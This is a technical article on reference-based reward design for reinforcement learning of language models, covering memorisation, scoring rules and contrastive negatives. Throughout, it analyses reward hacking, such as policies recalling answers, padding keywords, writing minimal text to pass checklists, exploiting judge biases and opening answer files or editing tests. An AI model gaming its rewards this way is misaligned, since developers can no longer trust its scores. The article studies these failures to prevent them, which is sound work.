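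Results of a source-level test also depend on how good each source's references are. Mount Sinai's labels were more likely than the other hospitals' to count pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, a classifier scored 5–11% higher on outside data than on its own source because the people labelling the outside images had agreed with one another more often. An improvement like that could mask the effect of source artefacts. Having two people label a sample from each source would show how much the sources differ in reliability.

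What counts as one source is not always obvious. Mount Sinai's inpatient and emergency departments used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, so a network could distinguish their images every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. A forum user who posts jokes in one community and tax advice in another may also be two sources. A developer whose references all come from one source has to collect some from elsewhere to test for artefacts. The developer doesn't need many, but the 39 positive cases in Indiana were too few for a conclusive test.

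### Keep warm-up references and answer files away from the reward

Developers often fine-tune a model on some references before reinforcement learning, to teach it the output format. The model can memorise the references during this warm-up, and later training does not reliably remove them. In one of Pappu and colleagues' experiments, a model memorised 319 code examples during fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on other data, it still reproduced between 43% and 47% of them, with little difference between weak and strong KL penalties. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that little research has examined how memorisation carries over from one training stage to the next.

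If the reward then uses the same references, the policy can score well from the start by repeating what it learned in the warm-up. Su and colleagues tested this on translating mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs of statements and translations, then ran GRPO on about 16,000 prompts, of which 0%, 30% or 100% had appeared in the warm-up. Outputs that did not compile received a reward of 0. A judge model scored the rest from 0 to 1 for how closely their meaning matched the reference. The table shows, for two sets of test problems, the percentage of outputs that compiled and scored at least 0.7.

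| Training | Gaokao-Formal | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 41.0 | 14.3 |
| Warm-up, then GRPO with no overlap | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Warm-up, then GRPO with 30% overlap | 48.6 | 22.9 |
| Warm-up, then GRPO with full overlap | 40.6 | 14.7 |

With full overlap, reinforcement learning produced almost no improvement. The run with 30% overlap had the highest reward during training, so a developer who chose between the runs by training reward would have picked the wrong one.

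Su and colleagues suggest that the reward was already close to its maximum on familiar prompts, leaving the model little to learn. They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that the run without overlap saw about 36,000 different problems across both stages, while the run with full overlap saw 20,000. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but both are reasons to keep the two stages' data separate. Each condition had only one run, so the small difference between 0% and 30% overlap could be chance. The same judge supplied the reward and the test score, which might have inflated the trained models' scores, but the share of outputs that compiled does not depend on the judge and followed the same pattern.

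Using each reference in only one stage leaves fewer for each stage, but this may not matter much. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on patients' health records, reports that a relatively small number of warm-up examples was enough, even when a language model had written some of them. A high score after the warm-up is not a good reason to enlarge the warm-up set. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a model warmed up on varied data without repeats scored 5% lower than one warmed up on repeated data, but 5.94% higher after both went through reinforcement learning.

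The policy must also be unable to read the references, which is mostly a concern for models that can run commands. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", explains that Epoch AI's own tests block network access and delete each project's history after the date of the issue, because the later history contains the human fix. A training environment needs the same precautions. If the policy can open the answer file or edit the tests, that will often be the easiest way to raise the reward.

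A policy that only writes text can still find an answer in its prompt. Suppose our forum policy receives the user's posting history along with each thread. If the history includes a later post in which the user quotes the reply, the policy can copy the quoted text. Ending the history just before the reply was posted prevents this.

Leaving too much out of the prompt can make a task impossible. Some of Su and colleagues' problems asked for a value, such as the sum of an infinite series, and the correct Lean statement had to contain that value. The researchers therefore added the answer to the prompt ("Show that the answer is 6"). The reward was meant to measure translation, so supplying the answer did not reveal anything being tested.

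### Decide how many references, sources and repeats to use

With one reference per prompt, a good output that differs from it can score badly. Several references give credit to more of the good outputs, but someone has to write or generate each one. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of long-form writing, had five texts for each prompt, one from the policy before training and four from other language models. Building the dataset cost about $609 in fees and took 76 hours of GPU time, while the judge cost $54 in fees per training run. Human experts would cost far more, and in our forum example only one real reply exists. Extra references also do not prevent memorisation, because the policy can recall any of them.

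Mixing sources reduces what a model gains from learning any one source's habits, provided that the source does not predict the answer. In Zech and colleagues' pooled data, the source did predict the answer, and balancing the pneumonia rates across hospitals closed the gap between scores at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. But balancing usually means discarding data. Their balanced classifier trained on a much smaller sample and scored 0.732 on unfamiliar data from Indiana, while the classifier trained on all the unbalanced data scored 0.815. Of the classifiers trained on samples of the same size, the balanced one scored highest in Indiana. Developers should therefore balance their data if they have plenty, but if they have little, they may do better to keep everything and measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar sources.

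Repeating prompts gets more training out of a small set, but it also gives the model more chances to guess an answer by luck. Duplicates in the data can hide how often each problem is repeated. The original DAPO file contains 100 copies of each problem, so a single pass with 8 rollouts per prompt would sample each problem 800 times, twice as many as the 50 passes in the earlier example of the answer 204. Su and colleagues made one pass with 8 rollouts. No single number of passes is safe for every task, but Chen and colleagues' model stopped improving on new problems after about five, so it makes sense to track held-out reward from the first pass and stop when it levels off.

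If a program generates new prompts, as in RandomCalculation, there is no need to repeat them. This only works for tasks like arithmetic, where the program can compute the answers. The problems will also share patterns that come from the program, so the developer still needs a test from another source. New tasks written privately by experts cover a wider range, but OpenAI calls that approach "resource-intensive".

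### Choose references that the policy can sometimes beat

The last choice is how good the references should be. Training against the best available text can work badly. Lei and colleagues used a judge to compare each output with a reference. The reward was 1 if the output was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against references of different quality and tested it on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

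| References | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy's own earlier texts | 86.80 |
| Texts by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Texts by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best text for each prompt | 82.51 |

Training against the best texts left the model worse than it was without reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues explain that the policy hardly ever beat these references at first, so positive rewards were too rare to learn from. With weak references, the policy soon wins nearly every time, and the reward stops distinguishing a good text from a better one. The evidence for this is weaker, since using the policy's own texts as references came within 0.2 points of the best result.

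Lei and colleagues addressed this by changing the reference during training. Each prompt started with its weakest text as the reference, and whenever the policy's output beat it, the next comparison on that prompt used a slightly stronger one. This raised the WritingBench score to 87.23, compared with 86.51 when they mixed the references in no particular order. They also chose prompts whose best text was much better than the policy's own, because those left the most room to improve. With fixed references from Qwen-Plus, this selection raised the score from 85.91 to 86.98.

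This assumes that the policy should produce better output than its references. When the aim is to imitate a source, the references should be faithful to that source. Our forum user's careless, misspelt reply is the right reference for its thread, and replacing it with a better-written one would train the policy to imitate someone else.

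## Choosing how outputs are scored against the reference

Once the references are ready, the developer has to choose the similarity score s. In another invented case, someone asks our forum user whether to move out of a flat without giving notice, and the user's reply, "bad idea, you'll lose the deposit", becomes the reference. Some scoring rules give a higher score to the rollout "good idea, you'll lose the deposit anyway" than to "don't do it, they'll keep your deposit", because the first is worded more like the reference, even though it gives the opposite advice.

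### Exact match

Under exact match, both rollouts earn nothing:

r(x, y) = 1 if a = a*, and 0 otherwise,

where a is the answer in the output and a* is the reference answer. The rule suits arithmetic, multiple choice and other tasks whose answers are short and have few correct forms. Even there it rejects some right answers, because a plain text comparison treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different. Developers of mathematics models therefore often use a program such as SymPy, which recognises many equivalent expressions.

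Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that their SymPy checker could not verify at least 40% of about 22,000 training examples from Numina, a large collection of mathematics problems. These included answers that state an inequality for every real x. When a language model re-examined the test answers that the checker had rejected, measured accuracy rose by about 25%.

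These false negatives can teach the policy the answer key's notation, which is an artefact of the source. If two rollouts in a group are right but only one uses that notation, GRPO makes that one more likely and the other less likely.

The easiest exploit is to guess or recall the answer, as with the answer 204 earlier. Asking for a free response instead of offering four options makes lucky guesses rarer. The checker should also read only one marked answer, since a policy could otherwise list many numbers and get the reward if any of them matched.

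### Word overlap and keywords

The formula for BLEU, which came from machine translation, is

BLEU = B · exp(¼ · (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)).

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, counting each sequence at most as many times as it appears in the reference. B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. If only single words are counted, the correct paraphrase in the forum example scores 0.14 because it shares one word in seven with the reference, while the opposite advice shares five in seven and scores 0.71.

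Scoring by overlap works best when the task largely fixes the wording, as in technical translation. In open-ended writing, the policy can raise its score just by using phrases that recur across the source's references.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Character-R1*. They used 650 samples from the CharacterBench benchmark to train models to play fictional characters, and part of the reward was overlap with a reference reply, measured by BLEU. They describe BLEU as a soft constraint that moves the policy towards the reference early in training. They say the randomness of sampling later keeps the policy from settling on the exact text, which prevents overfitting.

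They offer two pieces of evidence. The overlap reward levelled off at a fairly low value during training instead of climbing quickly. And when they removed it, the average CharacterBench score of their Qwen2.5-7B model fell from 3.832 to 3.774, although five of the 13 measures improved. The second result suggests that the reward was useful, but it doesn't test for overfitting.

The plateau is also weak evidence, because it would look the same if sampling had not produced more of the reference's words or if other parts of the reward had outweighed the overlap. BLEU is highest for an exact copy, so GRPO still favours any rollout that comes closer to one. Sampling also becomes less varied as training concentrates probability on the best-scoring replies. Measuring the item gap in overlap would be a better test.

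Scoring keywords instead of all the words leaves the policy free to phrase the rest. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, a language model picked out each reference's key points and a few keywords for each, about 15% of the text in total. For one key point, the score was

length of LCS(K*, K) / max(length of K*, length of K),

where K* and K list the keywords in the order in which they occur in the reference and the rollout. LCS is the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of keywords that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. The content reward averaged this score over the key points. Small programs that checked length, formatting and similar features supplied the other half of the reward.

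Suppose the keywords are "notice", "landlord" and "deposit". The invented rollouts below all contain every keyword, but the ordered score separates them.

| Keywords in the rollout | Share of keywords present | Ordered score |
|---|---|---|
| notice, landlord, deposit | 1 | 1 |
| deposit, landlord, notice | 1 | 0.33 |
| notice, landlord, deposit, notice, landlord, deposit | 1 | 0.50 |

When the researchers replaced the ordered score with the share of keywords present, the policy padded its outputs to include more keywords. Qwen2.5-3B's average score on five open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as the 18.1 it scored with no content reward.

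A rambling text that contains each keyword once, in the right order, still gets an ordered score of 1, so the length checks are also needed. The choice of keywords matters too. Picking 15% of the words at random as keywords, after removing common words, lowered the average to 27.0, while using one reference instead of three lowered it only to 30.7.

### A language model as the judge of similarity

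A language model acting as a judge can recognise that the first forum rollout agrees with the user and the second does not. The developer gives the judge the prompt, the reference and the rollout, asks how closely the rollout agrees with the reference, and uses the number it returns as the reward. This suits summaries, dialogue and free-form answers, where good outputs vary in wording but should agree in content.

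The cheapest exploit is to say more. Suppose a reference makes two points. One rollout makes eight, including both of the right ones, and another makes two, of which one is right. (These figures are invented.) If the judge measures only how much of the reference a rollout covers, the first scores 1 and the second 0.5. The F1 score also counts precision, the share of the rollout's points that are in the reference:

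F1 = 2 · coverage · precision / (coverage + precision).

The eight-point rollout has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the shorter one. Gandhi and colleagues obtained wordy replies, as one would expect from a reward that favours coverage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had their judge penalise unsupported content, and their similarity reward worked better.

Penalising extra points doesn't stop the policy from finding texts that the judge misreads. Tang, Wang and colleagues used a judge only for evaluation, taking the majority of five verdicts, partly because training on judge scores makes over-optimisation more likely. A judge that only decides whether one marked answer matches the reference should make fewer errors than one that rates a whole essay, because it has less text to misread.

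In *Echo-N1*, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged empathy fairly well with instructions thousands of tokens long, but its performance collapsed when the developers shortened them. They considered the long version too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning, which needs thousands of judgements.

### The log-probability of the reference

Some references, such as mathematical proofs, are too long for exact match and too hard for a judge to compare reliably. For these, the policy can generate reasoning c for the prompt x, and the reward can be the log-probability it then assigns to the stored answer a*, log π(a*|x, c).

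Rewards of this kind can train the policy directly on the reference. Tang, Wang and colleagues maximise the average of the reward over all the reasoning that the policy might write:

L = Σ π(c|x) · log π(a*|x, c), summed over c.

A change in the model's weights alters both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇L = Σ ∇π(c|x) · log π(a*|x, c) + Σ π(c|x) · ∇log π(a*|x, c).

Because ∇π = π · ∇log π, both sums are averages over reasoning sampled from the policy, and the gradient becomes

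∇L = E[ log π(a*|x, c) · ∇log π(c|x) + ∇log π(a*|x, c) ].

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens reasoning that makes the reference more probable. The second raises the probability of the reference's tokens, whatever the reasoning was. This is the supervised fine-tuning update, except that the prompt includes the policy's reasoning. If the policy writes no reasoning, only the second term remains, and the method is supervised fine-tuning.

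Exact match has no such second term. In the earlier example, where the answer was 204, most groups contained no correct rollout, so they left the policy unchanged. With the second term, every rollout would change the policy.

The size of the change makes memorisation more likely. If 204 is a single token, the second term raises its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to 1 − π(204|x, c). This factor is 0.99 if the reasoning wrongly arrives at 198 and leaves 204 with a probability of 0.01, but 0.05 if sound reasoning has already given 204 a probability of 0.95. The update is therefore largest where the reasoning supports the answer least, and the policy can learn to print 204 after this prompt regardless of what it has just written.

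Tang, Wang and colleagues saw signs of this on MATH. They multiplied the second term by an adjustable weight, and values between 0 and 0.01 generally worked best. They speculate that with larger weights the model memorised answers and overfitted more than ordinary reinforcement learning does. With a suitable weight, their best version matched reinforcement learning with a SymPy reward on the test problems, although the SymPy run had a higher training reward. Using log-probability therefore need not cause more overfitting if the direct push towards the reference is weak.

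That version averages the reference's probability over several rollouts before taking the logarithm. Differentiating the average shows that each rollout's share of the second term is

wᵢ = π(a*|x, cᵢ) / Σ π(a*|x, cⱼ), summed over j.

If one of four rollouts assigns the answer 204 a probability of 0.90 and the others assign it 0.01, that rollout receives 97% of the weight. If all four assign it 0.01, each receives 25%, and the policy again learns the answer without supporting reasoning. The averaging therefore helps least on problems that the policy can't solve.

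On a set of long proofs, Tang, Wang and colleagues found the opposite of what they had seen on MATH. A weight of about 1 worked well, and removing the second term made the reference proofs in the test set less probable. They suggest that the reasoning was only an outline, so the model still had to learn to write out the proof, and that overfitting is less of a risk with long texts. But they measured only the probability of the reference proofs, which is close to what training had optimised, and did not check whether the model's own proofs were correct.

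A log-probability reward also favours the reference answer's wording over other correct ones, so it trains the policy towards that wording and any other patterns in the source's data. The SymPy reward improved accuracy on Numina without making the exact reference answers more probable, presumably because SymPy accepts equivalent forms.

A developer can drop the second term by treating the log-probability as a fixed number, roughly as Gurung and Lapata did in a method for writing stories. The policy must then find useful reasoning by sampling, as it would with exact match. It can still memorise, for instance by writing a recalled answer into its reasoning, which makes the reference more probable.

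### Checklists

A checklist divides the reference into separate requirements, and the reward is the share that the output meets. It suits tasks with identifiable parts, such as an explanation that must mention certain facts. The easiest way to exploit it is to do the minimum that meets each requirement.

Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) observed this in *ACTG-ARL* when they trained a model to write abstracts in the style of biology papers. Each prompt listed eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism studied and the type of data. Another model filled in the same eight attributes from the finished abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the prompt. The checklist came from the prompt, but one drawn from a stored abstract would have the same weakness.

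Training raised the share of matching fields, but the policy began to write single sentences. One sentence, about synaptic plasticity in fruit-fly larvae, scored 8 out of 8, although real abstracts in the dataset averaged about 300 tokens. One of the attributes it had to match was naming no specific disease, which is easiest to do by writing very little. The collapse was visible in MAUVE scores, which measure how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones.

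Hu and colleagues fixed this by adding supervised fine-tuning to the training objective:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + γ · fine-tuning loss.

They made the fine-tuning examples by sampling several abstracts per prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and keeping the one that matched the most attributes. They started with a high γ and gradually reduced it. The resulting model matched nearly as many attributes as the one trained on the checklist alone, and its MAUVE score stayed high. Combining the ROUGE reward with likelihood training had similarly fixed the summarisation model described earlier.

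Another safeguard is to give checklist credit only when the final answer is right. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, trained models to answer questions by following a chain of eight links through about 128,000 tokens of documents. The checklist contained the people, places and other entities along the chain. A correct answer earned

r = 0.7 + 0.3 · (share of entities named / highest share in the group),

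and a wrong answer earned 0. In a second version, wrong answers could also earn the 0.3 for naming entities.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 53.7 |
| Checklist credit for all answers | 57.1 |
| Checklist credit for correct answers only | 59.0 |

Giving credit for wrong answers is especially risky with GRPO. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only according to how many entities each rollout names, so on the hardest questions the policy would learn only to name more entities.

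Lin and colleagues conclude that giving credit for wrong answers led the policy to list likely entities from the documents. They infer this from the reward curves and don't report how many names it listed. The total reward ended higher than in the stricter version, as expected when wrong answers receive some credit, but the checklist part ended lower. That part should have risen if the policy had become good at listing the right entities. The drop from 59.0 to 57.1 is therefore better supported than their explanation for it. The looser checklist still did better than no checklist.

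Under the stricter version, responses grew longer, and around step 120 many reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. These responses received no reward, which pushed the policy back towards shorter ones. Without the limit, the reward would not have discouraged the extra length.

### Preference over the reference

All the rules so far give an exact copy of the reference the highest score or close to it. A pairwise reward instead asks a judge which text is better:

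r(x, y) = 1 if the judge prefers y to y*, and 0 otherwise.

A copy of the reference can at best tie with it, so the policy gains little by recalling it. This scoring suits creative writing, advice and emotional support, where the policy should improve on the stored text, but not imitation, because a reply can be better than our forum user's without resembling it. For imitation, the judge should decide which reply the user wrote, as in the Turing rewards of Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

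*Echo-N1* used references written by Gemini 2.5 Pro for conversations that called for empathy. It chose references that Gemini had rated 3 out of 5 and discarded prompts on which the policy already beat the reference reliably. This kept the comparison difficult without making success too rare. Lei and colleagues sought the same balance by changing references during training.

Comparison with a reference delayed reward hacking in this project but did not prevent it. A delay makes sense because comparison removes anything that affects both texts equally. If the judge gives high marks to any sympathetic reply to a sad message, the reference benefits too. But the policy can still win with a habit that the judge favours and the reference lacks, such as apologising every time. The reference doesn't change during training, so the policy can keep using such a habit once it has found it.

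Judges may also favour whichever text they read first. When measuring the accuracy of its judges, *Echo-N1* counted a judgement as correct only if the judge chose the same reply after the order of the two replies was reversed. A developer can apply the same rule to the reward, but this requires a second judgement per rollout.

### What a learned reward model adds

Developers can also use references to train a separate reward model R, which then scores outputs without looking at a reference. The training data consists of pairs in which one text is preferred, and the usual loss is

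−log σ(R(x, preferred) − R(x, rejected)),

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The model can score prompts that have no reference and recognise good answers unlike any stored text. It also keeps the targets at a distance from the policy, which helps to explain why Pappu and colleagues found so little memorisation after reinforcement learning.

However, the reward model can also memorise. It may learn shortcuts in its dataset, such as which model wrote each response. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) examines this problem. If one model wrote 80% of the preferred texts and 20% of the rejected ones, a reward model could choose correctly much of the time by recognising that model's style, just as Zech and colleagues' classifier could rank X-rays by hospital. The policy could then raise its reward by copying the style.

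The empathy judge in *Echo-N1*, which learned from pairs of replies generated with Gemini, may have had this weakness. It was right 93.3% of the time on test data like its training data, but 69.0% of the time when another model, Kimi-K2, had written the replies. Those replies were not harder for every judge, since Gemini's own accuracy as a judge rose from 88.8% to 92.0%. The drop could mean that the empathy judge had learned features of Gemini's writing, but the two test sets may have differed in other ways.

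*Echo-N1* also reports overfitting in a judge trained by reinforcement learning. When the judge was rewarded only for choosing the right reply, its training reward soon levelled off and its accuracy on held-out data then fell. With two options, faulty reasoning still leads to the right choice about half the time. Multiplying the reward by a score for reasoning quality kept held-out accuracy improving.

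*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* compares several of these rules on the same 10,000 prompts, with references written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average score on five open-ended benchmarks and the extra time per training step for the smaller model, relative to random rewards.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | n/a |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.7 | 36.3 | n/a |
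| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 0% |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 0.67% |
| Probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 | 6.43% |
| Checklist applied by a language model | 28.3 | 37.2 | 6.05% |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 8.28% |
| Ordered keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 | 0.71% |

BLEU did worse than fine-tuning on the same references. The learned reward model did better, but it favoured longer responses throughout training. The paper's own method scored best, so that result needs independent confirmation, and the middle three rewards are too close together to rank. More usefully, the comparison shows that a rule that takes little compute can compete with a large judge if it checks the right parts of the reference.

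The table below lists a suitable task for each scoring rule, the easiest way to exploit the rule, and the first countermeasure to try. Generic text can score fairly well under several of these rules, and contrastive negatives are the more direct remedy.

| Scoring rule | Suitable task | Cheapest exploit | First countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Short answers with few correct forms | Guess or recall the answer | Ask for answers that are hard to guess |
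| BLEU | Text with largely fixed wording | Reuse the source's common phrases | Score the meaning separately |
| Keyword coverage | Explanations that need particular facts | Pad the text until every keyword appears | Score order and repetition, and limit length |
| Similarity judge | Summaries, dialogue and free-form answers | Include every plausible point | Penalise unsupported content |
| Log-probability of the reference | Long references that are hard to check | Memorise the reference's tokens | Reduce the weight of the supervised term |
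| Checklist | Tasks with identifiable parts | Mention each item without doing the task | Require a correct final answer, or add fine-tuning on full-length texts |
| Preference over the reference | Writing that should improve on the reference | Add whatever the judge favours | Compare in both orders and check the winners with a different judge |
| Learned reward model | Prompts without references | Copy the style of the preferred writer | Balance writers across preferred and rejected texts |

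## Adding contrastive negatives to the reward

Under a similarity score, "Sorry, that sounds rough, hope it works out" can earn credit on almost any thread, because it partly matches most of our forum user's replies. If the reward also takes off points when the rollout resembles the user's replies to other threads, the platitude no longer gets a net benefit from these partial matches.

### The margin and InfoNCE rewards

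For a prompt x, let y* be the right reference and y₁ to y_K be K contrastive negatives. The margin reward is the similarity to the right reference minus the mean similarity to the negatives:

r = s(y, y*) − (1/K) · Σ s(y, yₖ), summed over k.

A rollout that resembles all the texts equally scores 0, however strong the resemblance.

The InfoNCE reward takes its name from a loss used to train encoders, which turn texts or images into vectors. It is the log of the softmax share that the right reference wins against the negatives:

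r = log( exp(s(y, y*)/τ) / [exp(s(y, y*)/τ) + Σ exp(s(y, yₖ)/τ)] ).

The reward is negative and approaches 0 as the share approaches 1. The temperature τ controls how much a difference in similarity affects the reward. At a low temperature, the negative closest to the rollout accounts for most of the penalty.

In an invented example, a prompt has one right reference and three negatives, and τ is 0.1.

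| Rollout | Similarity to right reference | Similarity to negatives | Margin | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.58, 0.62 | 0 | −1.40 |
| Specific, partly right answer | 0.55 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| Memorised reference | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

When the reward is similarity alone, the generic text scores 0.60 and the specific answer 0.55. Both contrastive rewards score the specific answer higher than the generic text. The memorised reference still scores highest, because a copy of the right reference resembles the negatives only as much as the references resemble one another, so a lookup table still scores close to the maximum.

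InfoNCE shrinks the memorised reference's lead over the specific answer from 0.45 to 0.09. If GRPO sampled these three rollouts as a group, their advantages would be −1.17, −0.10 and 1.27 with the margin reward, and −1.41, 0.63 and 0.78 with InfoNCE. Training with InfoNCE would therefore reinforce the specific answer almost as strongly as the memorised one.

This lasts only while the policy writes generic text. Suppose a later group contains four specific answers and four copies of the reference. Their rewards differ by only 0.09, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also small. The advantages become −1 and +1, the same as with the margin reward. Without the division, they would be about −0.05 and +0.05.

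Averaging the negatives also matters, because subtracting their sum would give the specific answer a reward of 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, while gibberish that resembled none of the four texts would score higher, at 0. All the rollouts in a group should be scored against the same negatives. Otherwise, a rollout could gain an advantage just from being given easier ones.

The idea was used earlier in image captioning, where models tended to write captions that would fit many pictures. Dai and Lin (2017) trained a captioning model to give a higher probability than an existing model did to a picture's own caption, and a lower probability to captions from other pictures. Luo and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning by rewarding captions from which a separate model could pick out the right picture.

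### Other methods called contrastive

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, use the word for something else. Before reinforcement learning, they sample several baseline responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them with a reward model. During training, they subtract the mean of those scores from the score of each new response:

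r = R(x, y) − mean of R(x, baseline responses).

The subtracted number depends on the prompt but not on the rollout. If the baseline responses to our forum prompt averaged 0.60, every rollout's reward would fall by 0.60, and the generic text would still score higher than the specific answer. With GRPO, the subtraction would have no effect, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any number common to the whole group.

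Shen and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that does not compare rollouts within a group. On all four test sets, their 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against ordinary PPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.1 to 28.0 percentage points. GPT-4 judged the responses, and people decided the cases where GPT-4 was inconsistent or undecided. A baseline of this kind makes updates less noisy, which may explain much of the improvement, but it does not discourage generic text.

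The same cancellation can occur in a reward that contains negatives. *GRACE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to write an explanation of a document before turning the document and explanation into a vector. The reward was the similarity between this vector and that of a matching search query, minus the query's similarities to unrelated documents. Only the explanation of the matching document varied within a group, so the terms for unrelated documents were the same for every rollout and cancelled out.

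GRACE raised the average score on a benchmark of text vectors by 11.5 points across four models. The negatives cannot have contributed to this gain if the code follows the paper's equations, because they cancel when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that performance was sensitive to the weight of a second term containing hard negatives. That term also cancels in the equations, so the sensitivity may come from chance or from code that departs from them. A negative can affect GRPO only if the reward compares it with the rollout itself.

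Developers can also use negatives to train a reward model with the pairwise loss from the previous section. During reinforcement learning, the reward model then gives each rollout a single score without comparing it to any negatives. If the reward model has learned to give generic text low scores, the policy will receive less reward for producing it, but the policy can also exploit whatever the reward model failed to learn. Much of the 2026 research on choosing negatives concerns reward models, so it provides only indirect evidence about margin and InfoNCE rewards.

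### Penalising recall with altered prompts

A developer can penalise recall by changing the prompt so that the right answer changes, and using the old reference as a negative. For example, the developer could edit the forum thread about leaving a flat without notice to say that the landlord has agreed to it and returned the deposit. The old reference, "bad idea, you'll lose the deposit", is then wrong and can serve as the negative.

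If a policy recites the old reference, its answer has a similarity of 0.40 to the new right answer and 1.00 to the negative, so its margin is −0.60. A specific answer to the new question has similarities of 0.55 and 0.35, for a margin of 0.20. Over the original and altered prompts, the average margin is 0.10 for reciting the old reference and 0.275 for answering specifically.

This comparison assumes that the policy treats the two prompts alike. A policy that notices the change can do better, as the last two rows of the table show. (All the figures are invented.)

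| What the policy does | Original prompt | Altered prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the old reference on both | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gives a specific answer to both | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| Recites on the original, gives a specific answer to the altered prompt | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Recites a memorised reference for each | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The altered prompt discourages recall only when something in both versions triggers it, such as the opening sentence. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so it still reinforces recitation on the original. If the altered prompts are fixed, the policy can memorise their answers too. A stronger version leaves out the originals and makes new alterations on each pass through the data, so that no answer recurs often enough for the policy to memorise it.

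Each new alteration needs a new right answer. For arithmetic, a program can compute it, but nobody knows how our forum user would have replied to a thread they never saw. A developer could write a plausible reply, but the policy would then learn the developer's guess.

With exact-match scoring, altering the prompt provides most of the training signal against recalled answers, even without an explicit negative. If changing a number in the mathematics problem changes its answer from 204 to 187, a policy that still prints 204 gets 0. Giving 204 a reward of −1 helps when all the rollouts are wrong. A group with five answers of 204 and three other wrong answers would normally produce no update, because all eight score 0, but the penalty would move the policy away from the recalled answer. It would also make the other wrong answers more likely, so the penalty should be small. The developer can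 also use the altered prompts to test for memorisation if some are kept out of training.

### What each kind of negative removes

If the right reference and a negative share a feature, an output with that feature is more similar to both, so the feature adds little to the margin. The developer should therefore look for negatives that share the shortcut with the right reference but don't show the skill.

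| Negative | Shortcut it removes | Shortcut it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another source's reply to the same prompt | Generic text and repeating the prompt's topic | Copying the source's habits |
| The same source's reply to another prompt | Generic text and copying the source's habits | Repeating the prompt's topic |
| An edited near-miss | Matching the wording without the right content | Avoiding marks left by the editing |
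| A later step of the same solution | Writing something relevant, or even true, that does not follow yet | Making mistakes that no later step contains |

Other users' replies to the same thread work well as negatives when the goal is to imitate our forum user, because the user's emojis help to distinguish the right reference from the others. If the goal is a general skill, these negatives do harm because they reward the policy for sounding like its source. When the negatives are the same user's replies to other threads, adding emojis doesn't increase the reward, because all the replies contain them. Training only on this contrast therefore does little to preserve the user's style. Training a policy to simulate the user probably requires both kinds of negatives.

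### In-batch negatives from web text

The easiest negatives to collect are the other prompts' references, which are already in the training batch. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models this way on chunks of mathematical web text, each split into an opening and its continuation. In a batch of 32 chunks, each opening has one right continuation and 31 negatives, which gives 992 pairs across the batch. The reward model learned to score the right continuation above the others.

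RewardBench v2 tests whether a reward model prefers good responses to bad ones. Training on 11 million tokens raised average accuracy on it by 1.0 point with batches of 8, 6.7 points with batches of 16 and 7.7 points with batches of 32. These gains are based on the best scores reached at any point during training, so they may overstate what a developer would get by stopping at a point fixed in advance.

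The difficulty of the negatives seemed to matter even more than their number. When splits fell only at sentence boundaries, the gain was just 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues explain that this discarded many chunks, leaving batches of unrelated passages whose continuations were easy to reject. Allowing splits mid-sentence kept neighbouring chunks of the same text together, but it also changed the task, because the right continuation then had to complete a broken sentence. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from harder negatives.

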